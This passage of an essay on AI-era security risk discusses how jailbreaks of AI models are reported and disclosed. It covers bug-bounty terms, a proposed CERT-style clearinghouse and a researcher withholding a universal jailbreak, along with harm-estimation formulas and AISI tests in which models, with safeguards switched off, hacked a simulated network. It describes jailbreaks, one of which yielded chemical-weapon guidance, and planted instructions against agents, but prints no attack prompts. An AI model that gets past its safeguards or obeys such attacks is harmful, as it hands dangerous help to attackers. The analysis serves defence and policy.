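These percentages can't refer to all 264 companies, since only 48 mention AI. If they refer to those 48, about 13 companies accepted jailbreak reports. Companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that resemble traditional ones, such as access to someone else's data. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with a database of AI incidents and found that most of the incidents concerned harmful content, a category companies were much less likely to accept reports about.

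The survey shows that a member of the public who happens to find a jailbreak often has no obvious place to send it. It doesn't show that the other companies ignore jailbreaks, because some may hire their own testers. It also gives a small maker of data analysis software the same weight as OpenAI.

In September 2025 the NCSC and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggested principles for how companies could run such programmes. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* explores how far cybersecurity methods can help with AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, the principles cover both programmes that pay for reports and those that accept them without paying, and draw on AISI's experience of judging a Gray Swan contest.

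Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main advice. A company should define what counts as a success, look for and address weaknesses itself before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. The two agencies warn that sorting through reports can take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't make a model safe. They leave open how to handle attacks that work on several models, how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, and how public the programmes should be.

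The advice to fix known weaknesses first is sensible, since otherwise a company pays outsiders to tell it what it already knows. Reproducible reports are necessary too, but they leave the company with a collection of working jailbreaks, which it has to guard as carefully as any other dangerous tool.

### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal

As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both paid for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even those it has already fixed. Neither company's terms make clear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

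Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it started after the model's withdrawal, is much more open. Anyone can submit without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing, but the programme doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference between the two programmes reflects outside pressure more than the severity of the risk. That seems plausible, although fixing the model also does less to reduce the risk from biological information, because the answers remain dangerous after the fix.

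Their other examples are worse. Google told users to use the feedback buttons in its product, where they have no space to explain a method and are not promised a reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies leave reports unanswered partly for fear of lawsuits, since a written record that a company knew about a danger could help someone sue it. They offer no direct evidence that this explains any particular case. Their complaint about NDAs is stronger, because an NDA that lasts until the flaw is fixed protects the public, whereas a permanent one mainly protects the company's reputation. Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, asks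 why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

They want companies to do four things now:

- limit NDAs to the harmful answers and full prompts, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay
- publish the criteria for judging severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert
- accept reports all year, for both weapons and cyberattacks
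- share jailbreaks and countermeasures with other companies

Later, they would set up an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would check who was submitting, grade each jailbreak, tell every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a reward from a fund that the companies finance, and report how often jailbreaks occur and how long companies take to fix them. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities took a small step in this direction by releasing FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports into CERT/CC's process.

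Both writers have an interest in better terms for outside testers, and Gleave's organisation tests models for the companies. But their proposal would also expose testers to independent grading, and it deals with most of the problems that CERT/CC's model has with jailbreaks. Its weak point is the clearinghouse, because a thief who got into it could take working jailbreaks for every leading model before any company had fixed them. The clearinghouse could reduce that risk by storing the prompts separately from the general descriptions and deleting the prompts once the companies had what they needed.

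### The jailbreak that Pliny withheld

In July 2026 Pliny, who had published a GPT-OSS jailbreak the summer before, claimed to have a universal jailbreak but decided not to release it. This was a notable change because he was known for publishing his jailbreaks, and he had no good options.

If he posted the jailbreak, anyone could use it until the company responded, and people could try it on other companies' models even after that. If he entered a closed programme, he might never be allowed to discuss the jailbreak. Anthropic's open cyber programme covered only Fable 5. Withholding the jailbreak at least prevented thousands of people from copying it and left him free to share it privately.

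Withholding a flaw doesn't stop other people from finding it, however. In its report on GPT-5.6, published that month, OpenAI disclosed that AISI's testers had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. The testers were experts with privileged access, so this tells us little about novices. But it suggests that a skilled criminal wouldn't need Pliny's help, and such a criminal can use a jailbreak for as long as the company doesn't know about it.

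Outsiders also can't judge a jailbreak they haven't seen. Customers can't tell whether they should worry, and anyone could claim to have one to get attention. Pliny could have published a digest of the prompt, the kind of short fingerprint used in digital signatures. When he later released the prompt, anyone could have confirmed that he had it in July. Somebody independent would still have to run the prompt to confirm that the jailbreak worked.

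When Barton-Cooper and Gleave published their proposal on 3 August, they wrote that there was still no safe way to disclose a jailbreak for weapons information outside the companies' own programmes. Under their scheme, Pliny could have sent his jailbreak to the clearinghouse, which would have tested it, told every affected company and let him take credit after the embargo.

### Three ways to spread the news

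Someone in Pliny's position can publish everything, publish only that the jailbreak exists and how severe it is, or share the details among companies.

| | Everything | Existence and severity | Sharing among companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a working attack | Everyone | Nobody | The companies, and whoever they leak it to |
| Who can fix it | Every company that notices | Only a company that also gets the details | Every company included |
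| Can outsiders check the claim? | Yes | Only through an independent tester | No |
| Pressure to fix it | Strong | Moderate | Weak |

Publishing the full details of a flaw worked best when exploiting it took some skill or a fix was ready. Anyone can copy a published jailbreak, so using it takes no skill. A company can often block the prompt quickly, but users keep the answers they got in the meantime, which matters a great deal if the answers are about weapons and hardly at all if they are rude poems. Full publication is easiest to defend when the harm is minor or when a company has ignored private reports for months.

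Project Zero already announces that a flaw exists without giving the details. Since July 2025, it has named the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. The policy aims to shorten the wait between a supplier's fix and its arrival on users' devices (Willis, 2025). The same could work for jailbreaks. An announcement might encourage attackers to keep searching, but it would reveal little, because AISI has already said that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The public learns more from the jailbreak's severity and the number of days the company took to respond. Those figures are only as reliable as whoever assigns them, which is a reason not to leave the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale entirely to the companies.

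Sharing among companies is the only one of the three that lets everyone fix a common weakness before attackers learn of it. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement for this among its members, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to use it more and to publish how much they use it. Each additional recipient adds to the chance of a leak. If ten companies each had a 2% chance of leaking a jailbreak, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the companies tell nobody else, customers and governments can't know whether they fixed anything.

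For models that companies run themselves, the disclosure methods work better in sequence. The finder shares the details with the affected companies, and within days someone independent publishes that the jailbreak exists and how severe it is. The technique itself is published after the fixes. The embargo could last weeks, or end sooner if attackers are already using the jailbreak.

This sequence fails when the same jailbreak works on an open-weight model, because the last step would give everyone with a copy a permanent way past its safeguards. The finder could keep the exact prompt secret indefinitely and publish only a general account. That gives limited protection, since people can remove an open-weight model's trained refusals without a jailbreak. For these models, a report helps most if it reaches the developer before they release the weights.

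## What the cases have in common and how to estimate the risk

How long to keep a flaw secret depends on how many people would exploit it, how easily they could do so and how much harm each would do. People with little skill can now attempt an attack in every field from cryptography to biology, but what an attack requires and the harm it does vary greatly between fields.

| Target or method | Cost of trying | Discovery cost | Reuse cost | Lasting fix? | How harm grows with successes |
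|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern ciphers | Almost nothing | Very high (about $100,000 of AI time for HAWK) | Almost nothing, if the attack is practical | Yes, a better cipher, but not for data already intercepted | One break can expose every user |
| Industrial controllers | Low | Low to get in, very high to plan lasting damage | Low to get in, high to damage a different plant | Yes, but replacement takes decades | With the number of sites, plus occasional serious accidents |
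| Fraud and phishing | Cents per message | Low | Low | For logins, not for persuasion | In proportion to victims |
| Jailbreaks | Almost nothing | $24 to over $14,000 with a ready-made toolkit | Almost nothing until the company blocks it | Rarely | Slowly for most requests, but one answer about weapons may be enough |
| Planted instructions | The cost of an email | Low to moderate | Low | Only by limiting what the agent may do | With the number of agents and what each can reach |
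| Break-ins with AI agents | About $4 per site | About $50 per success | Lower, wherever the same flaw exists | Yes, for each known flaw | In proportion to victims, faster if they share a supplier |
| Biological weapons | High | Very high | High | No | One success could be a catastrophe |

Biology is the only case in which even attempting an attack takes a lot of effort. The laboratory work takes months, and the next attacker has to repeat nearly all of it. Planned sabotage of a factory, such as Stuxnet, is also hard to repeat. In most of the other cases, the first success takes far more effort than the second.

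The most lasting fixes, such as passkeys and the rule that stops the clinic's agent from emailing outsiders, don't require anyone to judge whether a request is honest. Jailbreaks and investment scams have no such fix, because a model or a person has to decide whether to comply with each request.

The last column matters most for deciding how many successful attacks are tolerable. A thousand card thefts do roughly a thousand times as much harm as one. A thousand jailbreaks that produce the same ransomware tutorial do much less than a thousand times the harm of one, because the tutorial is available to criminals after the first few. With a contagious virus, the first success could do most of the harm.

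### Multiplying people, attempts and chances

A simple estimate of the harm in a year is

Expected harm = N × a × p × h

where N is the number of people who try, a is the average number of attempts per person, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. This is the textbook formula of threat, vulnerability and impact, with the threat counted in attempts, so it multiplies where Anthropic's score for banned accounts adds. The misuse safety case for biology uses the same kind of product, but separates patient attackers from impatient ones.

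Suppose 10,000 people each make 20 attempts at a system that stops 99.99% of attempts. The expected number of successes is

10,000 × 20 × 0.0001 = 20

If the attempts are independent, the actual number of successes will usually be between 11 and 29, and the chance that nobody succeeds is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 500 million. Yet each attacker has only a 0.2% chance of succeeding in 20 attempts. About 9,980 of the 10,000 attackers would fail every time and might well conclude that the system was secure.

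A billion people guessing at a 128-bit key make far more attempts and still have almost no chance, because p, the chance that each attempt succeeds, is so much smaller. AI safeguards are much weaker than that. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attackers succeeded in the remaining 8.5% of cases, 200,000 attempts would produce 17,000 successes. Most novices would do worse than the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests, and the figure covers only the model's own refusals, so the filters around it may catch more.

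### Three systems that stop 99.99% of attempts

Very different systems can have the same block rate because it is an average. In the table, the number of attackers rises from 10,000 to 100,000, and all the new attackers are novices.

| Why 99.99% of attempts fail | Expected successes, 10,000 people | Expected successes, 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has the same small chance | 20 | 200 |
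| Ten skilled people succeed once in ten attempts, and nobody else ever does | 20 | 20 |
| There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the barrier has a hole anyone can use | 20 on average, but almost certainly 0 and otherwise 200,000 | 200 on average, but almost certainly 0 and otherwise 2 million |

If only skilled attackers succeed, adding novices doesn't increase the risk until someone gives them a working method. Gray Swan's November contest partly fit this pattern, since all the successes came from about a quarter of the participants. Applying the average participant's success rate to the general public would overstate the risk from people working alone and miss the risk from people who copy the best participants.

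The last row describes a barrier that stops all unskilled attackers alike, such as a well-designed firewall rule. Ten million novices are no more dangerous than ten as long as the barrier holds, but they can all get in if it has a hole. The owner therefore gains little from counting attackers and should look for holes instead.

Owners also learn different things from testing these systems. If every attempt has the same independent chance of succeeding, 30,000 failures in a row are good evidence that the chance is below about 1 in 10,000. But if 30,000 novices all try the same few tricks against a barrier, their failures show only that those tricks don't work. A few testers with varied methods would give the owner much better evidence.

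### When everyone copies one success

Now suppose that one of the 20 successful attackers posts the method online, and the company takes five days to block it. If all 10,000 people copy it and use it once a day, they succeed 50,000 times before the fix. The original 20 successes are then only 0.04% of the total, which is

Total successes = N × a × p + N × c × u × T

where c is the share of people who copy the method, u is how often each uses it per day, and T is the number of days until the fix. The block rate affects only the first part of the sum, because a method that has already got past the safeguards keeps working until someone fixes the weakness.

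Real methods rarely reach everyone, but if only one person in 100 copied this one, the copiers would still succeed 500 times in five days. That is 25 times the 20 successes by people who discovered an attack themselves. To keep copied successes below 20, the company would have to block the method within about five hours.

Better safeguards still help against copying, because fewer discoveries give people fewer chances to publish. Suppose each discoverer has a 5% chance of posting the method, and everyone copies it if so:

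| Attempts stopped | Discoveries | Chance that someone publishes | Expected copied successes, fix in five days | Expected copied successes, fix in one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 20 | 64% | 32,000 | 6,400 |
| 99.999% | 2 | 10% | 4,900 | 980 |

In this example, cutting the attackers' success rate by 90% prevents about 85% of the copied successes, and fixing the problem five times as fast prevents 80%. For a company that already blocks nearly all attacks, the faster fix may be much cheaper.

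T might be hours for a company that runs its own model and years for a water utility, and it has no limit for an open-weight model.

This calculation probably exaggerates the harm from copying, because it treats all successes as equally harmful. Many people who copy an attack are only curious, like most of those who downloaded Firesheep. The person who discovers an attack may have a particular victim in mind and know what to do after getting in.

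### How many people would attack

Far more people could attack than usually do. In 2011 roughly two billion people used the internet, many with weak passwords and outdated software, but most got through each year unharmed. Florêncio and Herley tried to explain why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011).

Florêncio and Herley argue that the common security saying "a system is only as strong as its weakest link" is true for someone attacking one chosen target, but not for someone attacking a million people at once. The mass attacker pays to attack everyone but earns money only when an attack succeeds, so the return depends on how well people protect themselves on average. Someone's password may be their dog's name, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than the accounts are worth. As with the scam emails, the money from successful attacks has to cover the cost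 of the failed ones.

Attackers also compete with each other. If two thieves find the same bank account, they can't both empty it. They still need mules to move the money, so many attacks that researchers have demonstrated never become common.

This explanation was convincing in 2011, but it depends on attacks costing too much, and AI has reduced many of those costs. A program can now search public posts for a dog's name for a few cents. The explanation also applies only to attackers who want money. Bored teenagers don't have to make a profit, and neither did the hacktivists who opened a valve in Norway.

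The 2016 breach of the ride-hailing company Uber shows how many opportunities criminals used to pass up. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) recounts how two criminals hired a programmer to test leaked passwords against private code repositories on GitHub. They found more than 100,000 that worked. They ranked the organisations these belonged to by website popularity and attacked Uber, which came first. They used only one other set of credentials before their arrest, so more than 99.99% went unused.

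Many of the unused credentials probably led to nothing valuable, and several may have belonged to the same organisation. Still, the criminals clearly had far more targets than they had time to investigate. Sanabria calls the ratio of criminals to potential targets each organisation's "saving grace". The Cairn campaign spent roughly $4 per target. At that rate, $10,000 would pay for AI agents to investigate about 2,400 targets. An organisation that used to be safe because it was 500th on a criminal's list should no longer count on that.

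### What happened when anyone could buy an attack

Denial-of-service attacks provide better evidence about how many people will attack when they need no skill. These attacks flood a website or home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Services called booters typically charge a few tens of dollars a month to carry them out, and the customer only has to enter the target's address. Many customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

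When police closed the booter Webstresser in April 2018, it had about 136,000 registered users and had carried out some four million attacks, according to Europol, the EU's police agency. That is about 29 attacks per account. Roughly four billion people were using the internet at the time, so Webstresser had about one account for every 30,000 of them. The share of people willing to buy an attack could be higher, since customers could use other booters, or lower, since some people register several times or never buy anything.

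The number of attackers also responds to police action, though not always to the most visible kind. Researchers at Cambridge and other universities, including Ben Collier, Daniel Thomas, Richard Clayton and Alice Hutchings, examined five years of attack data in *Booting the Booters* (2019). They found these effects:

| Action | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|
| Well-publicised court cases | No consistent effect |
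| Closing a single booter | A significant but short-lived fall |
| The closure of a booter market on the site HackForums in 2016 | A fall for 13 weeks worldwide |
| The FBI's seizure of booter sites in December 2018, along with arrests | A fall of about a third for at least 10 weeks |
| British police adverts telling people who searched for booters that using them is illegal | Growth stopped in Britain while attacks kept rising in the United States |

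The success of the adverts is the most surprising result, because they were cheap and nobody went to prison. They probably worked because many potential customers were not committed criminals and some may not have known they were breaking the law. But Britain and the United States could have differed for other reasons at the time, so this evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial.

The market also recovers. A study by many of the same researchers of a larger international operation that began in December 2022 found that the first wave cut attacks by 20–40%, the second had very little effect, and many of the seized sites were back within days under new addresses.

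Police would find it harder to do the same to AI-assisted hackers who use Cairn or a similar free tool, because arresting an operator would not disable the copies people already have. Police could still act against people who illegally resell access to commercial models. Adverts might deter a curious beginner searching for a hacking agent, but are unlikely to influence a state-backed group.

### When one success would be a catastrophe

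If a single successful attack could kill millions of people, the chance of at least one success matters more than the average number of successes. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) examines this problem by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has mostly drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

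Bostrom's clearest example imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. His argument is roughly as follows:

- People's motives vary so widely that at least a few would use such a weapon, even at great cost to themselves.
- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from secretly doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
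- Countries also lack reliable ways to solve serious problems that require all of them to cooperate.
- So if a sufficiently destructive technology becomes easy enough to use, someone will almost certainly cause a disaster.

Bostrom does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball. He discusses how the world might protect itself if it does, including through extremely intrusive surveillance, which would itself be dangerous.

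The following calculation uses invented numbers throughout. Suppose a technology gives a billion people the ability to attempt mass destruction, one in 100 million of them attempts it each year, and 1% of attempts succeed. The expected number of successes per year is

1,000,000,000 × (1 / 100,000,000) × 0.01 = 0.1

The chance of at least one success in ten years is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. For that chance to fall below 1%, attempts or successes would have to become about a hundred times rarer.

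The main objection is that few people want to cause destruction, and few of those go through with it. Most adults can drive a car into a crowd, but hardly anyone does. Suppose the one person in 100 million in the example only intends an attack, and only one in 100 such people completes the months of work needed to attempt it. The chance of a disaster within ten years then falls from 63% to 1%. The argument therefore depends heavily on how many people follow through, which nobody has measured for weapons like these.

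Airline pilots are a rough comparison because they always have the means to kill many people at once. Investigators have blamed about half a dozen airliner crashes since 1980 on a pilot's deliberate act. If the world had around 200,000 airline pilots on average, that is about one such crash per 1.5 million pilot-years. This is far more frequent than one in 100 million per year, even though airlines screen their pilots. But most of the pilots who crashed deliberately seem to have wanted to die, and they needed only minutes to act. The crashes suggest that murderous intent is less rare than the objection assumes, and that much of the protection may come from the need for months of sustained effort.

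AI affects rare intent and rare follow-through differently. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they operate. An AI agent can keep working on a computer break-in after its user would have given up, so follow-through may become much less of a barrier to cyberattacks. It remains a stronger barrier in biology, where someone still has to keep going back to the laboratory.

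### What capability tests leave out

Much of the published evidence on AI risk comes from tests of whether a model can complete an attack. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that such tests cover only part of a risk assessment. An assessor also has to estimate how often attackers would use the ability and how much harm they would do. In the formula, capability tests give some information about p, but very little about N, a or h.

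Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt an AI tool if it lowers their costs, lets them reach more targets, requires little expertise or gets past existing defences. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it enables people who couldn't have attacked before. A tool that saves experienced criminals time could be very profitable for them without enabling any new attackers.

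Their best evidence comes from phishing. ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and could write fluent emails, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023. An industry group saw phishing rise gradually until March 2023 and then drop suddenly, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away website addresses. That suggests scammers were short of addresses to host fake pages, and that writing the emails had never been their main difficulty. The German university experiment later supported this, since generic emails written by AI did no better than an old template.

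Lukošiūtė and Swanda also point to a decade of research on altering images so that AI systems misread them. Despite thousands of papers on these attacks, they found a striking lack of documented cases in which criminals had used the mathematically sophisticated kind to do harm. People who wanted to fool a camera generally did something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

Both examples are good reasons not to treat a test score as a forecast, but weaker reasons to expect attackers to keep ignoring AI. Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves mention that adoption might just be gradual, and by the autumn of 2026 criminals were using agents against more than a thousand websites in a single campaign. An assessor who waited for crime statistics before taking the earlier tests seriously would have had little time to prepare. Assessors would do better to use capability tests to find out which attacks have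 become possible, then look for early signs of adoption, such as falling prices or free tools.

### Why estimates go out of date

AISI reported in December 2026 that two models had solved its hardest hacking test, which shows how quickly p can change. AISI had spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional research company and has no planted flaw. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the test and the NCSC reviewed its design.

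AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, all tested without their usual cyber safeguards. The times and costs are from Constantin.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

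OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A risk estimate based on Sol's results would have been badly wrong within four months. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, so its true ability was probably above zero. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that it always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

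The models had advantages that a real attacker might not have. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no passwords. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks, and nobody was watching it or responding to the attack. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be able to do more than this test required.

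AISI also says that both Astra models did original security research, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen in these simulations before. This matters for unskilled attackers because an agent that can do research depends less on other people's discoveries. A novice would still have to get past the safeguards that AISI switched off, or wait for an unguarded model with the same ability.

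That wait may be short, since AISI has found that open-weight models' lag in cyber ability has shrunk since 2025. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects open models in 2027 to reach abilities comparable to those in the Zero Energy test.

The NCSC now says that any organisation's cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. It thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, especially at companies that don't meet basic security standards. It also says such attacks would probably be detectable, and warns against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

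An organisation that last estimated its risk in 2025 may have to revise almost every number except the harm from a successful attack. Free tools have increased the number of people who can try, agents have made each attempt less work, so each person can make more of them, and better models have raised the chance of success. If the number of people, the attempts per person and the chance of success each doubled, the expected harm would be eight times as high.

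Crime figures can lag behind these changes. According to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, experts had still not seen exploitation rise by 3 November 2026, although the NCSC later dated the increase in AI-assisted attacks to September.
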